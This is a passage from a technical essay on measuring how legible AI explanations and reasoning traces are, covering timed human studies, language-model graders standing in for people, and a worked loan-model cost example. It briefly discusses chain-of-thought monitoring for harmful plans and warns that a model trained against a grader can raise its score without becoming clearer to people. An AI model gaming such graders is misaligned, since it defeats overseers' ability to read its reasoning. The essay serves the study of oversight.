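| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts on separate lines | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more repetition | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant for food and for medical treatment, but the effect of repetition was not significant for either. The evidence is less clear for the effects of size (extra rules and terms). According to the paper's text, these effects were significant only for food, but the table gives much smaller p-values for medical treatment, so the two subjects are probably swapped in the text.

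These times suggest that a structural proxy should not weight every part equally. Five extra rules added about as much time as one extra concept. People also answered faster when the rules spelled combinations out than when they used named concepts, although the researchers had expected named concepts to help by making the rules shorter. Readers may have to look in two places when a rule uses a named concept.

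None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The task mattered more. People were less accurate on counterfactual questions than in simulation and took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them, so a time limit that suits simulation may be too short for counterfactual prediction. Slack and colleagues' participants were faster on counterfactual questions, probably because they had just worked through the original case.

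### How a strict limit turns delay into errors

Complexity may have hardly affected accuracy because people were told to put accuracy first. Those who found a rule set difficult could take longer and still get the answer right. Lage and colleagues expected that a time limit would turn the differences in response time into differences in accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the longer account of the same experiments, describes pilot studies in which people were given a time limit or told to hurry. Their accuracy was much lower, because they preferred answering as time ran out to leaving a question blank.

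Going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds. Suppose that readers get 90% of yes-or-no questions right on both rule sets when they have free time. With a limit of 45 seconds, 80% of them finish with the simpler rule set, but only 25% with the harder one. If the rest guess, the scores are

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.60$$

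With a threshold of 80%, both rule sets pass without the time limit, but only the simpler one passes with it. If the harder rule set is more accurate, requiring rules to be human-understandable lowers accuracy only when the test is timed.

Later studies have also found differences in time without differences in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer with the most strongly persuasive explanations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. Every kind slowed people down, but structured explanations did so less than unstructured ones. A tester who records only accuracy would call such formats equally legible, although the slower ones may be less legible to someone in a hurry.

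### Short explanations under time pressure

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested whether time pressure changes which explanation works best (*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*). Their explanations gave each input a weight showing how strongly it pushed the output up or down. Faithful explanations reproduced the model's behaviour near the case being explained as closely as possible, sparse ones had only two non-zero weights, and robust ones stayed the same from case to case. Others were both sparse and robust.

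Participants used the explanations for three tasks, again involving aliens. In forward simulation, they predicted whether a model would call an alien healthy or sick. In counterfactual prediction, they said whether a risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. In the third task, they judged whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement, as an auditor might check whether a lender's model had used an applicant's sex.

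Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues ran the tasks on simulated users, which were decision trees at most two questions deep, trained on ten examples. To imitate a person with little time, one version added up only the two largest weights. The simulated users did best with faithful explanations when looking for the forbidden measurement and with robust ones when making counterfactual predictions. In forward simulation, faithful and sparse explanations worked equally well, except when the simulated user could handle only two weights, where sparse ones worked better.

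The researchers then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw ten worked examples and answered 30 questions. In the time-pressure condition, the screen showed the time left for the whole test and a suggested time for each alien. Faithful explanations again worked best for finding the forbidden measurement. In counterfactual prediction, robust explanations were significantly better than sparse ones across all participants, but not significantly better than the other types. Among the better-scoring half of each group, they beat every alternative. Some people with robust explanations stopped reading them and worked out the pattern from the ten examples, so their scores partly reflect what they learned without the explanations.

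The paper reports that people under time pressure did better in forward simulation with sparse explanations than with faithful ones (p < 0.01), but its results table shows no significant difference between the two across all participants. Both can be true if the reported result covers only the better-scoring half of participants, whom the paper discusses in the preceding sentence. The groups had a median of ten people, so the result would then rest on about five people per explanation. Selecting people by their scores also narrows the spread within each group, which makes a difference look more reliable than it is. The researchers compared explanations only within each time condition and did not test whether the advantage of sparse explanations grew under time pressure.

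The model in the forward-simulation task also made short explanations work better. Its output depended on one measurement at a time, and a second measurement determined which one, so two weights could describe it well. The researchers had to add unnecessary weights to the faithful explanations to make them longer. With a model that used many inputs, a sparse explanation would save time but leave out part of what determined the output. The study therefore suggests that time pressure favours shorter explanations, but it can't show how much information is worth giving up for speed.

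### Relying on the AI to save time

Readers who run short of time can accept an AI's answer without checking it. Swaroop and colleagues measured this with puzzles in which people used a set of rules to choose a medicine for an alien. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and named a symptom that supported its choice. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with clocks on the screen and some without.

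| AI advice | Score without clocks | Score with clocks | Time without clocks | Time with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 s | 44 s |
| Before the person answers | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 s | 41 s |
| After a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 s | 55 s |

People who saw the advice first worked almost twice as fast when timed and lost only 0.03 points. Estimating their timed score by cutting off their untimed answers at 41 seconds would have greatly overstated the drop.

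But their good score under pressure is weak evidence that they understood the advice, since copying every recommendation would have scored 0.70. When the recommendation was wrong or only acceptable, they followed it 41% of the time without clocks and 59% with them. For people who had to answer before seeing the advice, the figure rose only from 36% to 44%, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice first. A tester who wants to know whether readers can catch errors under a time limit should therefore score the cases where the AI is wrong separately.

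Specialists also rely more on AI when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the pathologists' estimates and found that the AI's figure influenced them more under the ten-second limit. In about 7% of cases with AI advice, a pathologist replaced a correct estimate with the AI's wrong one. The limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A test that counts wrong estimates without measuring how far they are from the truth would therefore miss this harm.

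### Practice and fatigue

Practice and fatigue make response times depend partly on when in the session a question comes. A total time budget makes this worse, because readers reach the last questions when they are most tired and have the least time left. In *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), a study of time-pressure signals during arithmetic, one participant said the signals made her more anxious as she grew tired.

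Rosbach and colleagues let participants practise on three images, varied the order of the images, and left two weeks between the rounds with and without the AI. They also varied whether participants started with or without the time limit.

When the same people take timed and untimed tests, the timed tests may affect the untimed ones even if the order varies. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a clock. Once people had worked under time pressure, they stayed fast in later blocks without a clock, so those blocks no longer measured how people work without pressure. The researchers therefore assigned each person to only one condition in the second experiment. A tester who wants to plot score against time should do the same.

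### Learning a model once and reading each case

The $t$ in the legibility score combines the time readers spend learning a model with the time they spend on each case. If learning takes $L$ seconds, each case then takes $c$ seconds and the reader handles $n$ cases, the average is

$$\text{time per case} = \frac{L}{n} + c$$

Suppose an additive model takes 30 minutes to learn and 20 seconds per case after that. A written explanation of each decision takes two minutes to get used to and 60 seconds per case. An applicant with one decision to understand needs about 30 minutes with the additive model and three with the written explanation. A loan officer with 1,000 applications averages 22 seconds per application with the additive model and 60 with the written explanation. The additive model becomes quicker overall after 42 cases.

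Most of the experiments cannot separate these two times. In the studies by Lage and colleagues and by Swaroop and colleagues, every alien had its own rules, so participants had to read a new model for every question. The six seconds that each new concept added are therefore the time needed to handle an unfamiliar concept. The same concept might barely slow an officer who had used the same rules for months. In Nofshin and colleagues' study, however, people could learn the robust explanations once and reuse them, while the faithful ones could change with every alien.

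A tester can measure learning time and prediction time separately by letting readers study one model until their scores stop improving, recording how long that takes, and then timing them on new cases. The circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted took about a researcher-day each, almost all of it learning time. They would all fail a one-minute test, even though a researcher who has already spent that day may need only seconds to predict what a circuit will do with a new input.

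## Using language models in place of human readers

Human readers have to be recruited and paid, and they need rest, so many researchers now use a language model to test legibility instead. A model costs little, answers in seconds and can read far more than a panel of people. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) scored 84,396 reasoning traces, the text that language models write before their final answers. Even at 45 seconds per trace, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to read them all.

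Researchers use language models in place of human readers by having them grade a text against a rubric, predict another model's output from an explanation, or finish a solution that another model has begun. Simpler programs, such as Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers and the decision trees that Nofshin and colleagues used as simulated readers, can do some of this work too. In each case the $R$ in the legibility score is a machine, and its score can replace a human one only if people would have done about as well as the machine.

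### Grading a trace against a rubric

People who oversee language models would like to read the models' reasoning traces to catch any plan to do harm, but this works only if the traces are readable and complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a rubric that any capable language model can use to grade these two properties, called legibility and coverage, from 0 to 4. The legibility grade reflects whether the person who asked the question could follow the trace unaided, and the coverage grade reflects whether the trace contains every step that person would need to reach the answer.

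The instructions to the rater include sample grades for a question in English about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full working in English, starting from Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full working in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
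| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

A trace can include wrong turns and still get full marks, as long as it contains the necessary steps. Emmons and colleagues grade only hard tasks, because on an easy one the model may not need its trace and may write a justification after reaching the answer. They also leave out wrong answers, whose traces are often confused for reasons that have more to do with the model's ability than with how legibly it writes. The grades therefore don't measure whether a reader would notice a mistake.

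With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, five models from 2025 all scored close to the maximum on difficult science, maths and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of full marks for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. To check whether the rater favoured its own traces, the researchers repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most scores barely changed, but Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6% and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 99.2% to 97.8%. At a 98% legibility threshold, four of the five models would pass with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater and three with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

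Emmons and colleagues tested the rater in two steps. They first took a good trace for a chemistry problem and damaged it by hand, replacing explanations with flowery or nonsensical language or deleting parts of the derivation. They revised the rater's instructions until its grades matched the ones they expected, so the match is weak evidence of how well the rater grades new traces. They then damaged a larger set of traces automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing paragraphs or important steps lowered coverage scores.

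These tests show that the rater notices severe damage, but no panel of readers tried to follow the traces, so the tests don't establish whether a trace graded 4 is easy for people. A capable rater may also fill in a missing step without noticing that a person would be stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the rater's ability determines which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks for coverage.

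### An illegible model or a bad copy

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) had reported much worse results with a different rubric. GPT-4o graded how hard traces were to follow, giving higher scores to less legible ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 over three attempts at each of 100 graduate-level science questions. About a fifth of its traces scored 7 or more, and some were complete gibberish.

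DeepSeek-R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it for customers. Jose's requests had gone to a company called Targon. The blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with the same code and the same grader on a copy run by another company, Novita, and reported the results in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*:

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
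| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. Since the Novita copy's output was easier to read and more often right, the most likely explanation is that something was wrong with the Targon copy. Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the original results did not support some of the paper's claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the grader had given high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. A language model grader can therefore score every trace consistently and still give misleading results if the traces come from a copy that doesn't behave like the model people will use.

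Jose had also found that accuracy dropped when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its trace, which suggests that the illegible parts helped somewhat. This drop doesn't measure the cost of legibility, because cutting passages out of a finished trace leaves gaps, and the cost depends on how well a model does when it writes a legible trace from the start. The rerun comes closer to measuring that. On the questions where the Targon copy's traces were hardest to follow, its answers were wrong 78% of the time, while the Novita copy's answers to the same questions were wrong 48% of the time. Jose replied that illegible reasoning may still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help it more. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions, there was little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

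### Finishing another model's solution

Roytburg and colleagues measure whether a weaker model can use a reasoning trace, instead of applying a rubric. They collected traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They cut each trace at many points, gave the first part to a small model and had it finish the solution. The two small models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion), neither trained specifically to write reasoning traces.

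Let $f_p^{(W)}(x)$ be 1 if small model $W$ solves problem $p$ after reading the first $x$% of the trace, and 0 if it doesn't. For a reasoning model $T$, the average success at that point is

$$\mu_T(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|} \sum_{W \in \mathcal{W}} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} f_p^{(W)}(x)$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the set of small models and $P$ the set of problems. First-order transfer utility averages this over all the points $X$, which run from 2% to 100% of the trace in steps of 2%:

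$$\text{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu_T(x)$$

Suppose the small models solve 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the problems after reading a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of one model's traces. Averaged over these four points, its score is 0.60. If another model's traces give 30%, 30%, 30% and 90%, because the useful steps all come at the end, its score is 0.45. The small models reach 90% with either full set of traces, but the first set helps them sooner.

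The researchers also ranked the models on structural proxies such as the length of the trace and its redundancy, which is the share of steps that nearly repeat an earlier one. In this selection from their results, rank 1 is the shortest, the least redundant or the most useful to the small models:

| Model | Accuracy | Length | Redundancy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 |
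| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the least redundant traces but ranks second to last on transfer, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks second to last on redundancy and first on transfer. A likely reason is that short traces leave out steps that a small model needs but a strong model can do without. A team that chose a model by redundancy would pick almost the worst one for a small model to learn from or check.

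Long traces might score well on transfer only because they mention the answer early and then repeat it. Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the text before the correct answer first appears, and the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old one. The ranking also changed little when they swapped one small model for the other or adjusted for length.

The ranking may still be a poor guide for people, who read much more slowly than models. Traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 average about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need at least 11 minutes to read each one, compared with about two minutes for a trace from Gemma-3-12B, which averages 686 tokens. A reader with five minutes per solution might do better with Gemma's traces, even though the small models did better with Kimi's.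 Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and they note that legibility may differ between small models and humans.

The researchers also tested whether transfer predicts how well small models find errors. For maths problems, when they inserted an error into a trace and carried it through to the answer, a model's transfer score had a correlation of 0.90 with Phi-3-Mini's precision (the share of flagged traces that really were wrong). For logic questions the correlation was 0.82, but transfer did not predict what share of the wrong traces Phi-3-Mini caught. For science questions the relationship disappeared after an adjustment for length, probably because checking them takes facts that the small model doesn't know. So even when the readers are language models, a good score for finishing solutions doesn't always indicate a good score for detecting errors.

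### Why a correlation is not a cost

Across the models and datasets, the correlation between accuracy and first-order transfer utility was −0.39, so the more accurate models tended to write traces that helped the small models less. The legibility cost depends on only two models in a set, the most accurate one and the most accurate one that passes the test, so this correlation across all the models doesn't measure it.

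Suppose that, of nine models, the most accurate also has the best transfer score, but among the other eight, higher accuracy always goes with lower transfer. The rank correlation is −0.40, almost the same as the actual correlation. The legibility cost is still zero at every transfer threshold that any model can meet, because the most accurate model meets it too.

The rankings show how much accuracy someone choosing among the 12 models would actually lose by setting a transfer threshold. Without a threshold, the choice is GPT-OSS-120B, with an accuracy of 0.81. If the threshold admits only the top eight models on transfer, the most accurate is Kimi-K2-Thinking at 0.70, a loss of 0.11. A stricter threshold does not change the loss, because Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks first on transfer. Also admitting GPT-OSS-20B, which ranks ninth, reduces the loss to 0.05, and admitting the top eleven reduces it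 to zero.

A developer cannot use that calculation to estimate what GPT-OSS-120B would lose if its traces had to be easier to use, because the 12 models differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both accuracy and transfer. The developer would need to train two versions of one model, one with the legibility requirement and one without, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

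Following one model through its training removes some of these differences. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, in *Justified or Just Convincing?* At four stages of training, language-model raters read the models' answers and written justifications and judged whether each answer was correct. Training raised the models' accuracy on primary-school maths problems by as much as 56 percentage points, but hardly changed how well the raters could tell right answers from wrong ones. During the stage in which Tulu learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the raters' success at judging wrong answers that are hard to spot without a justification fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing made the errors more convincing. This is still not a measure of legibility cost, because neither model had a version trained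 to be easy to check.

### Predictions that ignore the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether explanations make much difference to how well language models, standing in for people, predict a text classifier's outputs. The classifiers labeled film reviews, news articles, emotions in short texts or occupations in biographies. The language models had up to 15 billion parameters and answered without a reasoning trace. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment with people, the classifiers had labeled half of the test cases correctly and half incorrectly.

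Some stand-ins saw examples of the classifier's outputs and an explanation of how it worked. Others saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, yet still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A stand-in that always gave the true label would score 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means that the stand-in also matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. These stand-ins had no information about the particular classifier, so they must have done the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes.

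Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly, and most predictions stayed the same. For one group of biographies, one explanation method used words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" to describe what the classifier associated with dentists. Another method listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Instructing the language model to reproduce the classifier's output, even where its own answer differed, generally lowered the scores.

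Poché and colleagues concede that this doesn't prove the stand-ins ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. Explanations helped most when the classes, such as anger and annoyance, were hard to tell apart and the stand-in could not easily do the task alone. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might make better use of the explanations.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1" prevents the stand-in from doing the task from its own knowledge until it works out which class is which. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. They tested an explanation that only names the class, such as "surgeon" when the classifier outputs Class 0. It contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real concept-based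 explanation method. Removing the word "surgeon" would not be enough, since "operates on patients" would also reveal the class.

For example, if a lender hides which output of a loan model means "reject", an explanation that mentions missed payments may mostly help the language model standing in for a human reader identify the "reject" output.

### Where stand-ins matched people

In several experiments, stand-ins led to the same choice of explanation as people did. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes SimEvals, which uses an ordinary machine-learning model, not a language model, as the stand-in. The model is trained on the information participants would see, paired with the right answers, and is then tested. A high score means the information contains what a reader would need to answer. The paper compares these scores with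 results from people on three tasks: predicting a model's output (with Hase and Bansal's results on income records), predicting whether the output would rise if one input rose, and detecting that someone had filled in missing ages with the average.

| Task | Information shown | Stand-in | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
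| Counterfactual prediction | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Finding the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When the stand-in did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. Small differences were less reliable. In counterfactual prediction, for example, the stand-in did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The stand-in's accuracy did not match people's at all. With a threshold of 80%, LIME easily passes the counterfactual test when the stand-in is the reader but fails when people are the readers. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace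 the test.

GPT-4 has also agreed with human readers on individual predictions about as well as they agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual questions, kappa was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and people. When the task was to predict which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.27 and 0.30. GPT-3, an older model, reached only 0.34 with people on the first task and 0.06 on the second. The instructions probably helped GPT-4, because they asked readers to judge what an explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for personal hunches.

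Hong and Roth used similar questions but found much less encouraging results. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. On a wider set of questions, they raised the accuracy of a weaker language-model judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the judges could decline to answer when they had too little information, while people had to guess. On the questions that both answered, judge and people gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had guessed at random. A tester who relied on the judges would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

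The stand-in's ability may explain some of these differences. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students and three language models judge answers to 40 competition maths problems, with and without the written justification:

| Reader | Answer only | Answer and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Language models answering at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models that could reason first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

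The justification added about 30 points for the language models that had to answer at once, because they could hardly judge an answer without it. The students could work the problems out themselves and gained nothing, and their small drop is within the range of chance. Without a justification, the students' agreement with the models was almost zero (a kappa of 0.07) when the models answered at once, and 0.48 when they could reason first. With a justification, it was about 0.50 in both cases. Testing with a model much weaker than the intended readers will therefore overstate how much an explanation helps them, while testing with a much stronger model may miss a benefit because the model hardly needs the explanation.

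### Checks before a stand-in replaces people

A tester who wants to use a language model in place of human readers should first give the same questions to the model and a sample of the intended readers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a method for deciding whether the model is close enough to the readers. The method compares the model with each human rater in turn, by how well each agrees with the remaining raters. The model may replace people if it does as well as at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower price.

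That procedure needs every rater to rate every item, which large studies seldom manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws a few human ratings for each item and measures how well they agree. It then replaces one rating per item with the language model's and measures again. Let $R_h$ be the agreement among people and $R_m$ the agreement in the mixed panel, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Leaving out an adjustment for the size of the panel, the language model passes if

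$$R_m + 0.1 \times (1 - R_h) > R_h$$

in at least 95% of many random resamplings of the items. If people agree at 0.60, the allowance is 0.04, so agreement in the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of five prompting methods for each, they passed in 95. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one legibility test is a poor reason to skip the check on another.

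Passing this check is not enough for a legibility test, because the check also accepts a language model that is more reliable than people. Greater reliability helps when the goal is to label data correctly. But if the model can follow a rule list that confuses loan officers, a lender relying on its score would overestimate how well the officers understand the list. For each group of readers, the tester should also compare the model's average score with theirs and check whether it fails on the same items.

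The stand-in also has to take the test without the explanation, since only the improvement counts as evidence for the explanation. If it already does well without one, the tester can score the cases where it agrees with the model being explained separately from those where it disagrees, as with specialists. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the model being explained is wrong, using several stand-ins and reporting each one's results separately. Where the class names are hidden, they would add an explanation that only reveals the names. If that explanation scored highest, it would show that explanations can do well on the test by leaking the names.

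A language model that passes these checks as a stand-in for human readers may become unreliable once developers train another model to score well with it, because the trained model can learn to raise its score without becoming clearer to people. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their grades for this reason. Kirchner and colleagues trained with a stand-in but then tested the solutions on people.

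Even a stand-in that ranks models as people would can give the wrong legibility cost if its scores are too high. Here are invented results for three loan models:

| Model | Accuracy | Stand-in's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 88% | 66% |
| B | 0.90 | 93% | 76% |
| C | 0.86 | 97% | 84% |

With a threshold of 80%, all three models pass when the stand-in is the reader, so the cost is zero. When people are the readers, only C passes, and the cost is 0.06. The tester could correct this by raising the stand-in's threshold to about 95%, but would need human scores to find that figure. With hundreds of candidate models, the stand-in can test them all first. People can then test the most accurate models on either side of the adjusted threshold, since those determine the cost.

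## Calculating the cost and checking it against other definitions

Once every candidate model has an accuracy and a legibility score, the legibility cost can be calculated with one subtraction, but it takes more work to check how much the result depends on the test, the threshold, chance, and how thoroughly anyone searched for a good legible model.

### Five loan models, five tests

All the figures in this example are invented. A lender has five models that predict whether an applicant will repay. The most accurate is a large set of boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The others are an additive model, a concept model that predicts from named concepts such as "steady income", a decision tree with eight leaves, and a list of five rules.

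The lender counts each model's parts (curves, concepts, leaves or rules). It then asks loan officers and lay readers to predict the models' outputs. It also shows the officers a mix of right and wrong outputs and records what share of the wrong ones they flag. The officers' false-alarm rate is the same for every model, so these shares are comparable. The boosted trees have far more than ten parts, and readers score below 60% with them on every test.

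| Model | Accuracy | Parts | Officers predict, no time limit | Officers predict, 30 seconds | Lay readers predict, no time limit | Officers detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 87.0% | over 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Additive model | 86.2% | over 10 | 84% | 61% | 66% | 74% |
| Concept model | 84.0% | over 10 | 83% | 72% | 82% | 71% |
| Eight-leaf tree | 82.5% | 8 | 93% | 88% | 90% | 63% |
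| Five-rule list | 81.0% | 5 | 95% | 94% | 93% | 58% |

For each test, the lender finds the most accurate model that passes and subtracts its accuracy from 87.0. With a limit of ten parts, that model is the tree, so the cost is 87.0 − 82.5 = 4.5 percentage points.

| Test | Models that pass | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten parts | Tree, list | 4.5 |
| Officers predict 80% of outputs, no time limit | All except the boosted trees | 0.8 |
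| Officers predict 80% of outputs in 30 seconds each | Tree, list | 4.5 |
| Lay readers predict 80% of outputs, no time limit | Concept model, tree, list | 3.0 |
| Officers detect 70% of errors | Additive model, concept model | 0.8 |

On 10,000 applications, a cost of 0.8 points means 80 more wrong predictions than with the boosted trees, and a cost of 4.5 points means 450 more.

Counting parts gives the same cost as the 30-second test because the same two models pass both, so the count is a good substitute for that test for these five models. It can't replace the error-detection test, because it accepts two models that fail that test and rejects the two that pass. A lender that relied on the count would choose the tree over the additive model and lose another 3.7 points of accuracy. Its officers would also catch 63% of errors instead of 74%.

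Real readers could well show this pattern. An officer who follows a five-rule list checks a few facts about the applicant and may never see the one that makes the output wrong. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people best predicted the outputs of the clear two-input model but hardly corrected its worst mistake.

If a lender needs its officers to predict 80% of outputs without a time limit and also detect 70% of errors, the additive model passes both tests and the cost is still 0.8. If the officers must make those predictions in 30 seconds, no model passes both tests and the cost is undefined. The lender would then have to look for more models, present the existing ones in another format, train its officers, or relax a requirement.

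### Moving the threshold

If the threshold for officers without a time limit rises from 80% to 85%, the additive model and the concept model both fail, and the cost rises from 0.8 to 4.5. The next table shows the cost at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Officers predict, no time limit | Officers predict, 30 seconds | Lay readers predict, no time limit | Officers detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
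| 70% | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | undefined |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | undefined |
| 85% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | undefined |
| 90% | 4.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | undefined |
| 95% | 6.0 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

When officers have no time limit, the concept model never determines the cost, because the additive model is more accurate and slightly easier to predict. In error detection, the additive model is the most accurate of the four and has the highest score, so the cost is 0.8 for thresholds up to 74% and undefined above that.

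Someone who sees these scores before choosing a threshold can report almost any cost from 0.8 to 6.0. The tester should therefore choose the threshold first, preferably based on how people will use the model. For example, if officers tell 1,000 applicants a year what the model is likely to decide, and the lender can accept 200 wrong answers, the threshold is 80%.

The lender could instead set the threshold relative to the officers' baseline, the score they get without seeing the model. If the baseline is 78%, requiring an improvement of ten percentage points gives a threshold of 88%.

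### Passes that depend on chance

The officers' average score of 84% with the additive model comes from a sample, and other officers would have scored differently. With 40 officers and a standard deviation of 15 points between them, the 95% interval for the average is

$$84 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{40}} = 84 \pm 4.6$$

or about 79 to 89. The threshold of 80 lies inside the interval, so the pass is uncertain.

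The legibility cost has no such smooth interval, because it can only take the values that the available models produce. The lender can find its range by calculating the cost twice, first counting every uncertain model as a pass and then counting every uncertain model as a failure. If every test had 40 readers and the same spread of scores, the results would be:

| Test | Clear passes | Uncertain | Cost | Range |
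|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers predict 80%, no time limit | Tree, list | Additive, concept | 0.8 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| Officers predict 85%, no time limit | Tree, list | Additive, concept | 4.5 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| Officers predict 80% in 30 seconds | Tree, list | None | 4.5 | 4.5 only |
| Lay readers predict 80%, no time limit | Tree, list | Concept | 3.0 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Officers detect 70% of errors | None | Additive, concept | 0.8 | 0.8 or undefined |

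The first two tests have the same range, although the lender would report very different costs for them. To see which values within the range are likely, the lender can resample its readers. A computer draws 40 scores at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the averages and the cost. It does this several thousand times. If a separate group of officers tested each model, the cost would come out at roughly these values:

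| Threshold | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% of draws | 4% | under 1% |
| 85% | 34% | 13% | 53% |

The lender can be fairly confident that the cost is 0.8 at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it could easily be 0.8 or 4.5, so it would be worth paying for more readers. Averaging the draws would be misleading, because the result is about 3.1 and none of the models has that cost. If the same officers tested every model, the computer should draw officers rather than individual scores, so that each officer's scores stay together.

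The closer a score is to the threshold, the more readers are needed. If the additive model's average stayed at 84, about 55 officers would be enough to bring the bottom of its interval up to 80, but it would take about 865 to show that the average is below 85.
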